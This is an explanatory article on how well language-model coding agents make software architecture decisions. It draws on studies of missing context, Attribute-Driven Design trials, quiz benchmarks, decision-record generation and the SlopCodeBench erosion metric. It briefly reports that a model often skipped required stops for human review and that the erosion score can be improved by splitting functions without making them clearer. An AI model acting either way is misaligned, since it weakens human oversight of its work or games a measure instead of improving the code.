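# Limits of language-model agents in software architecture: domain knowledge, poor specifications and the role of human feedback

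## Architecture decisions and the knowledge they depend on

Software architecture is the division of a software system into parts, the rules for how those parts may depend on each other, and the other choices that are hard to change later. Until recently people made all of these choices, but coding agents now make many of them too. A coding agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that works through a software task over many steps by reading and editing files and running commands and tests. Anyone who asks an agent for a whole system gets an architecture along with the code, even if they didn't ask for one. The quality of that architecture depends partly on the model and partly on the information it has about the company, its customers and the history of its software.

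### A shop, a payment service and a ledger

Suppose an online shop has a payment service, which charges the customer's card, and a ledger, which must record every payment in the accounts. The payment service can call the ledger directly and wait for an answer. This is simple, and the payment is recorded before the customer sees the word "paid", but the shop can't take payments while the ledger is down. Alternatively, the payment service can leave a message in a queue for the ledger to collect when it can. The shop can then keep selling during an outage, but the accounts lag behind the sales, sometimes by hours. A message may also arrive twice, so the ledger needs a way to recognise duplicates, and somebody has to keep the queue running.

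Neither design is better in general. Engineers call properties such as speed, security, availability and ease of change *quality attributes*, and an architecture decision usually improves one and worsens another. Other code also comes to depend on the decision. A year later the refund screen and the monthly accounts both assume one design, and anyone who wants to switch to the other must change them too. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) counts a decision as architecturally significant if it affects a system's structure, quality attributes, dependencies, interfaces or construction techniques, and the queue affects nearly all of these.

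Choosing well between the two designs takes several kinds of knowledge, and they live in different places.

| Kind of knowledge | In the payment example | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| General design knowledge | Queues absorb outages but can deliver a message twice | Textbooks, public code, technical articles |
| Requirements | How long the shop can afford to stop selling; how soon the finance staff must see a sale | A specification, if somebody asked and wrote down the answers |
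| Rules of the business domain | A refund may go out only against a payment already in the books | Partly law and accounting standards, partly the company's own practice |
| Facts about the organisation | Two engineers, neither of whom has run a queue; a plan to replace the ledger next spring | Budgets, plans, conversations |
| Reasons for earlier decisions | The team removed a queue three years ago after it booked a day's sales twice | Old documents, or the memory of whoever was there |

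A *specification* is a statement of what software must do and under which constraints. A language model can learn general design knowledge and the public part of the domain rules in training, because both are widely published. The remaining knowledge is specific to one company, and a model has it only if somebody supplies it or the agent can open a file that contains it. Some of it is *tacit knowledge*, which people in a project know and act on but have never written down.

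A model that lacks such facts still produces a design. Jahić (2026), in *The contextual gap in GenAI for software engineering*, argues that it must then assume them, as a person would, and that nobody may notice the assumptions. (The article ends by advertising courses in software architecture, though the argument does not depend on them.) Loukides (2024), in *Software Architecture in an AI World*, used the example of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. An AI could explain how to use it but not whether a given company should. Loukides considered discovering the context harder than packaging it for a model. Agents can now search a company's files, which makes some of that discovery easier, but they won't find what the team remembers about the double-booked sales if nobody wrote it down.

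### Who decides, and what they write down

Software teams often have no formal architect to hold this knowledge. Borowa, Nowak and Nowak (2026), in *Hidden or Formal Architects*, surveyed 54 people from different companies, most of them developers, and interviewed seven of them. In 38 of the 54 teams, nobody held the title of architect. Yet 21 respondents reported that an architect frequently or always took part in decisions, although only 16 teams had a formal one. The researchers infer that many teams have informal architects, whom colleagues treat as the architect because of their experience. The interviews support this inference. One interviewee described taking on the role while a system was being designed and then going back to ordinary development.

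The sample is small and mostly from Poland or elsewhere in Europe, and the share of teams without an architect depends heavily on who is surveyed. An earlier survey that recruited from software-architecture communities found that only 5 of 101 respondents had no architect on their projects. More important here, senior developers, specialists and technical leads often make the final decision, and architecture is only one of their duties. When they leave the company, the reasons for their decisions can be lost.

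People also don't always have elaborate reasons to record. *Software Architecture Decision-Making Practices and Challenges* (2016), a case study of three small and medium-sized firms, found that individuals decided mostly by intuition and experience, and that a lack of time and money made extensive analysis difficult. Even full-time architects write little down. In a survey of 279 of them, summarised by Borowa and colleagues, documenting decisions came last among their activities.

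The standard remedy is the *architecture decision record*, or ADR, which Michael Nygard introduced in the Cognitect post. An ADR is a one- or two-page document, kept with the code, that states one decision, the circumstances that led to it, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. For the shop, it might read, "We will call the ledger directly because the old queue booked sales twice. As a result, we cannot sell while the ledger is down." If the team later changes its mind, it keeps the record and marks it as superseded. Nygard argued that newcomers who do not know the reason for a decision can only accept or reverse it blindly, and either may do damage. Decision records are rare in open-source projects, according to earlier research cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026).

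### Can the knowledge be written down at all?

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a *theory* in the programmers' minds. He considered the code and its documents by-products, and thought the most important part of the programmers' knowledge could not be written down. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory of something means being able to do it well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to, justify why the piece is as it is, and see how best to fit in a new demand.

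Naur's argument depends mostly on that last ability. To fit in a new demand, a programmer must see that it resembles something the program already does, and Naur held that no set of criteria captures such resemblances, just as none captures the likeness between two faces. He therefore considered a program "dead" once its team has dissolved, even if it still runs, and thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the program's theory from the documents alone.

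Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and access to group A for advice. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, although the existing structure offered a simple solution that the documentation discussed at length. Group A spotted the problem at once each time.

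People write down a great deal about programs, and others use it successfully. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) describes code as the first medium of knowledge that can check its own contents. For example, a test can confirm every day, without a human reader, that a ledger records each payment exactly once. In an experiment reported in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026), one coding agent built another from a 926-word specification, and the new agent then built a third from the same text. However, a coding agent is a familiar kind of program, and the model already has much of the necessary knowledge from training. Specifying a shop's accounting habits would take more than 926 words, and somebody would have to know those habits before writing them down.

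Monperrus also concedes that goals, values and the reasons behind a choice cannot be executed, which matters for architecture. They can go into a comment beside the code, but no machine checks the comment. Code without tests has no automatic check of its behavior either. Of 41 repositories in Monperrus's own workspace that agents had written entirely, 33 had no test suite.

In *Holding A Theory*, Dominic Fox, writing as codepoetics, raises a different objection based on Naur's own story. Group B had the same information as group A but did not know which parts of it mattered. On this reading, documents that guided newcomers to the relevant parts could have conveyed more of the theory. This view has a precedent in *literate programming*, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed in the 1980s. The programmer writes an essay with the code inside it. In *A Literate Programming Environment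 for Human and Machine Agents*, Burke (2026) builds a language on that idea for people and agents to share, but leaves to future work the experiments that would show whether it helps.

Naur's "strictly impossible" is too strong. His argument from resemblance counts against a complete rulebook, but it has less force against a reader who recognises resemblances without rules. A language model may be such a reader, because it learned from examples. A more practical version of Naur's case still holds. Teams leave many reasons unwritten, and even a full set of documents does not guarantee that a newcomer will see which page applies.

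### What a coding agent does in a session

A coding agent is always new to the project it works on. It is built around a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. The model only produces text, so a program around it turns some of that text into actions. The model writes a request to open a file or run the tests, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write its next request, until it gives a final answer. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) calls one such run, from the first instruction to the final answer, a *session*, and the program that drives it a *harness*. In a wider sense, the harness also includes the instructions, tools, automatic checks and company standards that govern the model's work.

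The model does not change during any of this. As Burke explains, all continuity comes from text that the program feeds back into the *context window*, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, thinks that agents form something like Naur's theory while they work, since their logs are full of guesses about how a system behaves and attempts to confirm them. But they have to build it again in the next session, whereas a human newcomer who spends weeks reading code and talking to colleagues keeps the result.

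Developers fill part of the gap with *context files*, text files with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that the agent loads at the start of each session. A typical one lists the main folders and perhaps a few rules, for example that only one folder may contain code that accesses the database. Anthropic tells users of its agent Claude Code to include whatever they would otherwise have to explain again, such as architecture decisions. Claude Code also keeps its own notes on corrections, deadlines and decisions that it cannot work out from the code, so some knowledge carries over between sessions. The notes stay on one machine, though, so a colleague's agent starts without them. Anthropic also warns that the model treats both the files and the notes as context and may not follow them, and a context file can be wrong.

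The agent's work usually reaches the team as a *pull request*, a proposed change to the shared code. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about these tools, reports that most changes to his projects now arrive as pull requests opened by agents. Somebody reads and questions each change before it joins the shared code, and this *code review* is often the last point at which a person who knows about the double-booked sales can object to a new queue. Goedecke compares what agents produce for him with his own understanding of the system, and estimates that about a tenth of it ends up in his work. This is one engineer's habit, and it depends on knowing the system well enough to make the comparison.

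### How capable the agents are

Agents in late 2026 write code very well. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks of roughly five hours, and that Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, did so at tasks of roughly twelve hours. By November the task length was about a working week and doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's (2026) news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

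Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual open-ended tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The tasks were not architecture problems, but architecture decisions, like them, seldom have a reference answer to check against.

### Three ways to fail

Suppose an agent adds a message queue to a shop's system, and a week later the ledger records several hundred sales twice. The model may have lacked the skill to design a ledger that handles duplicate messages, despite having the information that messages can arrive twice. It may have lacked information because the brief didn't mention an earlier failure or the two engineers who had never run a queue. Or the flaw may have been visible in the pull request, but the change was too large for the reviewer to check in time. It matters which cause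 is at work because the first calls for a better model, the second for a better brief, and the third for a better way of checking changes.

An experimenter can separate the possible causes of a poor design by changing one thing at a time. To test for missing information, the experimenter gives the same model the same task twice, once with the missing facts in writing and once without. If the design is better with the facts, missing information was at least part of the problem. Ghimire and Damian cite a result of this type, in which a model's code followed the intended design more closely when the model had an architecture document. Such an experiment needs a control, because extra text can itself make the result worse. Anthropic advises keeping context files under 200 lines because models follow longer ones less reliably. Giving the incomplete brief to an experienced engineer also helps.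 If the engineer goes wrong too, the fault is in the brief. It is also useful to know whether the engineer asks a question that the agent did not.

If a model still fails when it has every relevant fact, the failure suggests a lack of skill, and a stronger model given the same facts should do better. Testing how well reviewers check code requires a different experiment, which keeps the code fixed and varies the reviewers. The experimenter plants known flaws and counts how many the reviewers find with more or less time, or with and without automatic tests.

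Real cases are usually harder to classify. In one of Burke's projects, an agent recalculated the date of an ancient poem from the positions of the stars. It noticed an inconsistency in the sample code almost immediately and asked about it, but it did not question an under-examined assumption in the human-written specification about the direction of a mountain from a town. The agent could find the inconsistency by reading the code, whereas questioning the assumption required it to doubt a claim about the world outside the files. That lapse could be described as a lack of information or a lack of skill in looking for it.

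Naur's compiler is even harder to classify. Group B's failure to use information it had on paper looks like a lack of skill, but its members were motivated professionals who lacked a sense of which pages mattered. Group A's review kept their harmful changes out of the compiler. Other programmers later took it over without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

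## Language models and professional architects on the same design problems

In *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2025) tested how well a language model designs software by giving it a design problem and having professional architects judge the result. They used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, in the code editor Cursor, and had it follow *Attribute-Driven Design* (ADD), a method that human architects already use.

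### Attribute-Driven Design, step by step

ADD starts from the *drivers* of a design. These are the main functions, the quality attributes, the fixed constraints, and concerns such as error logging that no customer asks for but somebody has to settle. Quality attributes usually take the form of a scenario with a number in it, for example that search results must appear within two seconds. The architect then goes through seven steps:

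1. Review the drivers and clear up anything ambiguous.
2. Pick the drivers that this round of design, or *iteration*, will address.
3. Choose which part of the system to refine. For a new system, the first iteration starts with the whole.
4. Choose *design concepts* that suit the drivers. These may be known patterns or ready-made components such as a framework.
5. Turn the concepts into actual parts, give each part its responsibilities and define how the parts connect.
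6. Sketch the resulting structure and record the decisions.
7. Check whether the iteration met its goal and whether another is necessary.

For the shop with the payment service, step 4 would be choosing between a direct call and a queue. Step 5 would be deciding which messages go into the queue and which program reads them. The researchers consider these two steps the hardest because of the vast number of patterns and products to choose from, and they expected a model to be most useful there.

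They gave the model a written description of ADD because models tended to invent steps when asked about the method. They also gave it a list of drivers, ranked by importance and difficulty, and a *persona*, a file instructing the model to act as a senior software architect with experience of cloud platforms, security and several other fields.

The model first reviewed the drivers and drew a diagram of the things the business deals with. It then wrote an iteration plan that assigned drivers to iterations, which fixed in advance when the design would be finished. As it worked, the model recorded all decisions in a single architecture document. In earlier trials, the researchers had kept a separate document for each iteration, and no overall design emerged. The model was supposed to stop after every step so that a person could review its work, but it often did not stop.

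### A proven design and two architects

The first test problem was a hotel pricing system from a textbook by Cervantes and Kazman, who based the chapter on a real system in production. The model received the same requirements as the book's readers, and its design broadly resembled the published one. Both designs split the system into *microservices*, small programs that run and change separately, and kept the part that changes prices separate from the part that looks them up. The researchers point out that these decisions are very common today, so the match shows little more than that the model can reach a conventional solution. The model may also have seen the book in training. When the researchers asked, it answered that it had no details of the case, but models' answers about their own training data are unreliable.

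For the second test, the researchers wrote a new case about a system for selling event tickets. Two experienced architects from the same company received the documents in advance, then went through eight drivers in a 90-minute meeting.

| Does the design satisfy the driver? | Architect 1 | Architect 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User login | Partly | Yes |
| Ticket selection | Yes | Yes |
| Payment processing | Yes | Yes |
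| Order confirmation | Partly | Partly |
| Ticket generation | Partly | Partly |
| Ticket delivery | Partly | Partly |
| Many customers buying at once | Partly | Partly |
| Recovery from a failure | No | No |

The architects objected that the customer's screen triggered every process in the model's diagrams, including ticket delivery, which would more sensibly start when a message arrives or at regular intervals. In the recovery scenario, a component inside the payment service moved operations to a backup region. The architects rejected this because recovery on that scale is not the job of a single service. The component also appeared nowhere else in the document. The researchers suspect that the model had not processed the files containing the detailed requirements, so some of these faults may have occurred because it did not use information that was available.

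The document nevertheless impressed the architects. The researchers had deliberately let most of the model's decisions pass to see what it would produce with little help. When they did question a decision, the model usually changed it. For example, it proposed a service mesh, an extra layer of software that manages traffic between services, but dropped the idea when the researchers asked whether the complexity was needed. An experienced architect knows to ask that question, but the researchers worry that a less experienced one would accept the first version. The study did not test whether a model might also give up a good idea after a bad objection.

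The researchers also had the model design the hotel system without ADD, in three runs with increasingly detailed document templates. The run with the least guidance produced the least detailed design. It also got a requirement wrong by sending prices to partner systems that were supposed to fetch them. The ADD version was more thorough, but it was also based on an iteration plan, so the comparison doesn't show how much ADD itself contributed.

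Two reviewers from one company are a very small panel, though *Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026) notes that small evaluations are common in this field. The journal version of the study, *Better Together* (Cervantes, Kazman and Cai, 2026), used four professional architects and reports that the designs satisfy their drivers, whereas the earlier version found that the design "partially" satisfied them. It still argues for human guidance, especially on the most critical and nuanced decisions. Because the panel also changed, the more favourable result does not by itself show that models had improved.

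### The choices of models and architects compared

Comparing a model's design decisions directly with an architect's is a stricter test than having the architect review a finished design, since a reviewer may accept a solution that he or she would never have chosen. Cervantes, Cai and Kazman (2026) made this comparison on several design problems in *LLMs as Assistants in Software Architecture Design*. The models suggested relevant options, but the architects often disagreed with the suggestions or distrusted them (the abstract gives no figure). The researchers attribute this to the models' inconsistency and frequent lack of context.

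In the shop's case, the missing context would include the two engineers' inexperience with queues. But if the architects worked from the same written problem as the model, they lacked such facts too. Their advantage would then come more from skill than from information, because they would know which facts were missing and how much those facts mattered.

Inconsistent answers can cause problems even when each is defensible, as the direct call and the queue are, because both may end up in one system. In the ticketing case, the model had organised several components in layers, then used another structure in a later iteration until the researchers pointed out the inconsistency. An agent that makes such choices while writing code has the same problem, and a reviewer is less likely to check its choices before they are implemented.

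Cervantes and colleagues conclude that people still need to make the final decisions. They recommend using models as a source of options and ideas, as a sounding board and for teaching.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either comparison with models from late 2026. In the ticketing case, the model skipped steps and made mistakes as the document grew. A model that handles long texts better should do this less often, but it would still lack the information about the two engineers.

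### What models know about architecture in general

A lack of textbook knowledge probably doesn't explain the disagreements. In *SAKE*, Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam (2026) wrote 2,154 four-option multiple-choice questions on software architecture and checked one another's work. They set aside 40 questions as worked examples and tested eleven models on the rest: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and 4.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek v3.2, Mistral Small 4 and Qwen3 235B. Without worked examples, all eleven scored between 91% and 94%.

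| Category | What the questions cover | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality attributes | Speed, security, ease of change and the like | 98.2% | 97.2–99.0% |
| Creational patterns | Standard ways for a program to create its objects | 97.1% | 95.2–99.0% |
| Behavioral patterns | How objects share work and communicate | 93.5% | 91.3–95.3% |
| Structural patterns | How small parts combine into larger ones | 91.8% | 89.4–93.1% |
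| Scalable practices | Designing for growth in load, data or staff | 90.8% | 88.4–93.0% |
| Architectural styles | Layers, microservices and other overall structures | 90.8% | 89.5–92.2% |
| Quantum computing | Systems that combine ordinary and quantum computers | 90.3% | 85.0–92.7% |
| Architectural solutions | Which design choice achieves which quality | 89.5% | 86.6–91.1% |

These scores may be a little low because the models had to answer within 10 tokens (words or word fragments), or 16 for the GPT models, and so could not write out their reasoning first.

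The models did worst on questions about architectural solutions, the category closest to an architect's daily work. They scored between 90% and 100% on these questions when the question was at most 134 words long, but only 84% to 88% when it was longer than 266 words. Across all categories, however, the shortest questions were the hardest. Santilli and colleagues think that longer questions about solutions introduce more options that are nearly right. This is plausible, but the comparison was not between long and short versions of the same questions, and judging from the percentages, only 39 of the short questions were about solutions.

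A multiple-choice question also supplies much of what an architect would normally have to work out. Suppose the question describes the shop, specifies that sales must continue during an outage, and offers a choice between a direct call and a queue. The right answer is the queue, and a model with knowledge of what queues are for will choose it. In the real shop, nobody has stated whether sales must continue. An architect has to think to ask, weigh the answer against late accounts and the cost of running a queue, and perhaps come up with an option that isn't on the list. The preferred answer can also change with the company's priorities, whereas a multiple-choice question needs one answer that is always right. Santilli and colleagues call a strong score "a necessary first filter rather than a guarantee" of good architecture work.

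Tests that ask for whole designs share this weakness to a lesser degree. According to *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026), earlier benchmarks usually gave models curated, self-contained descriptions, even though real requirements documents are seldom curated or self-contained.

### Earlier decisions as context

If missing context is a large part of the problem, supplying some of it should help. Researchers can test this with architecture decision records, because some projects keep a series of them. *Can LLMs Generate Architectural Design Decisions?* (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could write a relevant decision from a description of the situation, but the decision was not complete enough to remove the need for a person.

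Gupta, Feitosa and Dhar (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected more than 4,500 records from 750 open-source projects and put each project's records in order. They then gave a model the title of a record and asked it to write the rest. The prompt included no earlier records, all of them, the first few, the most recent few, or the few most similar to the new title. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.6 and Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

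The researchers scored each machine-written record by comparing it with the human-written one. Their main measure, BERTScore, estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match.

| Model | No earlier records | Last three records | All earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.820 | 0.844 | 0.842 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.838 |
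| Gemma 3 4B | 0.815 | 0.831 | 0.833 |

Every model did better with some history, and the small Gemma with three earlier records outscored the much larger Gemini with none. Gupta and colleagues conclude that context matters more than model size for this task, and recommend supplying the last three to five records. Choosing records by similarity instead worked about as well on average. It seemed to help when a decision depended on something the team had settled long before, although the researchers based this on an informal look at samples.

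The finding that a few records are as good as all of them might not hold for a company with hundreds of records. The average project studied had only about six, and most had between one and four, so the last five records were often the entire history.

It is also unclear what the models learned from the history. Gemini's records averaged about 1,120 tokens without it and about 680 with three earlier records, compared with 527 for the human records. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a project's format and brevity. A good answer can also score badly, because some human records link to a discussion elsewhere instead of giving the reasons, and a model that writes out full reasons then differs from the record it is compared with.

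More records won't help if nobody wrote down the reasons for a design decision. *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (2026) reports a similar limit for *commits*, the saved changes that make up a project's history. Four models were moderately successful at recovering design decisions from commits. According to the study, the limitations are likely to persist as models improve, because they lie in the commits themselves.

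### When a disagreement is an error

The comparisons with human records and with architects both use people as the standard. If an architect chooses the direct call and a model chooses the queue, the model has made a mistake only if the architect is right. General agreement among architects is at least some evidence that they are right, but without it, the model's choice may be just another opinion.

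Professional architects may not be a reliable standard for judging language models. In *Software Architecture Decision-Making Practices and Challenges*, the case study of three smaller firms, only one architect in ten reported using even a semi-formal method. *Applying empirical software engineering to software architecture* (2017) argued that architects lack a body of evidence and so rely on common sense and personal experience. Experience can be an excellent guide, but architects with different experience may well make different choices.

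On the ticketing system, the two architects agreed on seven of the eight drivers, but they worked for the same company and gave their verdicts in a shared meeting. Dhar, Kakran and colleagues (2025) obtained separate ratings in *DRAFT-ing Architectural Design Decisions using LLMs*. They had models write decisions and whole records using four techniques, ranging from a plain request to further training on old records combined with similar records as examples. People rated the texts produced by Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 4B without knowing which technique had been used, giving each text one to five stars for architectural soundness and for closeness to the human original.

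Two of the researchers rated 64 cases. Their agreement was between 0.21 and 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A senior architect and two junior ones rated 14 of the same cases, and agreement between senior and junior was higher, at 0.41 to 0.68. But they differed on decisions written from a description of the situation. The senior architect gave these an average of 4.2 stars for soundness when the model had seen similar records as examples, and 2.4 when the researchers had also trained it on old records, while the junior architects saw little difference. A likely reason for the lower score is that the extra training made the texts shorter and often removed the rationale. The texts the senior architect disliked had scored best on automatic measures of similarity.

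Every group of raters scored the models' decisions higher for soundness than for closeness to the human decisions. A model's decision could differ from the human one and still seem like reasonable architecture, even to raters who could see the human decision.

A fairer comparison would have several architects solve each problem independently, then count how often they disagree with one another and with the model. Suppose the model differs from each of two architects on nine problems out of twenty. If the architects differ from each other on eight, the model is hardly more of an outlier than a human colleague. If they differ on only one, the model's nine disagreements are strong evidence against it. The word "often" doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

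Some errors don't depend on anyone's preference. *Assistants, Not Architects* (2026) compared descriptions of networked systems by a model and by human experts, one property at a time. The researchers counted properties that the model got wrong or missed, as well as correct ones that the expert had left out. One model's description ruled out using Linkerd, which manages traffic between services, with Docker, which packages software to run on different machines, although only two particular versions had ever conflicted. An architect who believed the description would discard a workable design. The ticketing design's recovery component, which appeared in only one diagram, was also a mistake regardless of preference, as was the hotel design that sent out prices instead of letting partners fetch them.

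The models in these studies made mistakes that a careful reviewer could catch, and they also made choices that architects disliked. Nobody has yet measured how many of the disliked choices were wrong, so the evidence does not establish that models choose worse than architects.

### Designing in pairs with a chatbot

Most architects who use a model will work with it rather than leave the design to it or compete with it. In *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) observed 18 pairs of software professionals, with an average of 11 years of experience, as they designed an app for finding bicycle parking on a university campus. Each pair had up to 90 minutes and could use a chatbot as much as it liked. The sessions ran from September 2023 to February 2024 and used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, so although the paper was published in 2026, it covers an old and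 much weaker model.

Two pairs did not use the chatbot. Five used it to look things up, for example how to work with Google Maps, and eight had it draft parts of the design, which they then revised. The remaining three directed it while it wrote the whole design document. Participants generally checked the chatbot's answers. One pair kept three of the ten quality requirements it suggested, and another redrew a diagram by hand and found mistakes in the original. Novices checked the answers as carefully as experienced participants did.

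The drafts saved the pairs from starting with a blank page, but Jackson and colleagues found that the first draft also *anchored* the design, meaning that the pairs kept improving it and explored few alternatives. Only three pairs asked for another version. In one of them, the partners separately entered similar requests to compare the answers, which makes good use of a model's inconsistency.

People also settle on their own first ideas, and the study had no comparison group that worked without a chatbot, so it can't show that the pairs considered fewer alternatives than they otherwise would have, or that this made their designs worse. The researchers suspect that pairs who gave the chatbot most of the requirements at once may have received such a complete proposal that they saw no reason to look further. If so, giving a chatbot more context can improve its first answer but also discourage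 people from asking for a second one.

The pairs gave the chatbot less information than they had. Many passed on at least some of the requirements, but only four told it about constraints or decisions they had settled on elsewhere. One participant who avoided the chatbot wondered whether explaining the problem would take as much effort as solving it, which may well have been true for a bicycle app with a short written brief.

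## Agents that must build on their own earlier design choices

The architecture an agent chooses depends partly on its prompt. In *Architecture Without Architects*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot three times, each from a different prompt but with the same default settings.

| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Main parts of the result |
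|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of FAQs | 141 | 2 | FAQ loader, chat handler |
| Return structured data and check its format | 472 | 4 | Format checker, retries, fallback answer |
| Search a knowledge base, look up accounts, pass customers to a human | 827 | 6 | List of tools, loop that calls them, database |

Konrad and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and it can only be that, because the prompts asked for different features. A chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that repeats FAQ answers, whoever writes it. A proper test would keep the features fixed and run each prompt several times, since two runs of the same prompt can also differ. Still, the agent added a database that the third prompt, as the researchers summarise it, did not mention, and the chatbot's maintainers must now look after it.

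A poor design choice mostly causes trouble later, when the agent has to add features to its own code. Most coding benchmarks don't measure this because they give the agent one complete task and test the result once.

### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on adding features to code they wrote earlier. Its 36 programming problems are divided into 196 stages, or *checkpoints*, with three to eight per problem. The agent starts the first checkpoint with an empty folder. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its existing code, but no record of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its own earlier design from the code.

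The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. The agent chooses the internal structure. It never sees the tests, because tests can reveal how the researchers expect the program to be organised.

One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for an exact phrase or a regular expression, which is a formula for matching text.
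2. Do the same for JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code. A pattern such as `print($X)` should match any call to `print` and report what `$X` stood for.
4. Add rules for selecting code, and correct matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java too.

An agent that scatters assumptions about Python through its first version has to rewrite much of it at checkpoint 2, and perhaps again at checkpoint 5. If it gives each language a small adapter instead, it can mostly write new adapters. Checkpoint 3 is harder to prepare for, because matching text is a poor way to find where an expression begins and ends, so a program built entirely around it needs a second kind of search.

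In one solution, most of the decisions had ended up in a single 117-line function by checkpoint 5. It had a branch for each kind of rule, followed by more branches for each source of matches.

At checkpoint 1, the agent doesn't know that Go and Rust will be added later, but neither would a human programmer. By checkpoint 2, however, it is clear that the list of languages can grow, and the agent can reorganise its code then. The benchmark therefore tests both foresight and whether an agent will restructure its code once it has a reason to.

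### Measuring structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues observed that agents tend to patch new logic into existing functions rather than spread it across several functions. They measure this as *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity contained in its most complex functions.

The calculation starts with *cyclomatic complexity*, or CC, which counts the independent routes through a function. It is roughly the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. Each function then gets a *complexity mass*, which also takes account of its length:

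mass = CC × √(lines of code)

The square root keeps length from outweighing complexity. Erosion is the share of the total mass that belongs to functions with a CC above 10:

erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) ÷ (mass of all functions)

Suppose the online shop's payment program has three functions, and the shop decides to accept gift vouchers. This requires eight new decisions. An agent can add them to `charge_card`, or it can write a separate function for vouchers. (The example leaves out the line that calls the new function.)

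| Function | Before | Vouchers added to `charge_card` | Vouchers in a new function |
|---|---|---|---|
| `charge_card` | 12 × √36 = 72 | 20 × √64 = 160 | 72 |
| `refund` | 5 × √16 = 20 | 20 | 20 |
| `print_receipt` | 4 × √49 = 28 | 28 | 28 |
| `redeem_voucher` | – | – | 9 × √36 = 54 |
| Total mass | 120 | 208 | 174 |
| Mass above the threshold | 72 | 160 | 72 |
| **Erosion** | **0.60** | **0.77** | **0.41** |

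Both versions could pass the same tests. Adding to `charge_card` raises erosion from 0.60 to 0.77. Adding the new function instead lowers it to 0.41, even though the program as a whole becomes more complex. An agent can therefore improve its score by splitting long functions, even if the pieces are no easier to understand.

The threshold also matters in a program this small, because a function adds nothing to erosion at a CC of 10 but adds its entire mass at 11. The researchers tried nine versions of the formula, with different thresholds and weights for length, and reached the same general conclusions.

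They also measure *verbosity*, the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

### How recent models score

On Snorkel AI's current *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has the best strict score, 16.3% (32 of 196 checkpoints). Snorkel AI helped fund the benchmark. A checkpoint is strictly solved only if the program passes all tests for the new features and all tests from earlier checkpoints. The *isolated* score leaves out the earlier tests, and the *core* score covers only behavior that the specification states or shows outright.

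| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | $7.91 |

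GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 models in the original study. GPT-6 Astra solved only three more checkpoints, a small gain given how quickly agents improved at other software tasks over the same period. The leaderboard has no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Erosion scores may not be comparable across models, because the leaderboard doesn't list the prompts and some older entries match runs in which Orlanski and colleagues had asked for clean code.

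In the original study, no agent solved any problem from start to finish. Under the strict score, though, an agent that makes one mistake at checkpoint 2 and never repairs it also fails every later checkpoint, however well it builds the new features. The core scores show that the main features usually work.

Some failures may also come from missing information. The agents had to infer unstated edge cases, and in the code-search problem an example shows how to sort certain matches without giving the rule. The agents also had only the tests they wrote themselves, whereas a company's agent could normally run existing tests to find out if it had broken something.

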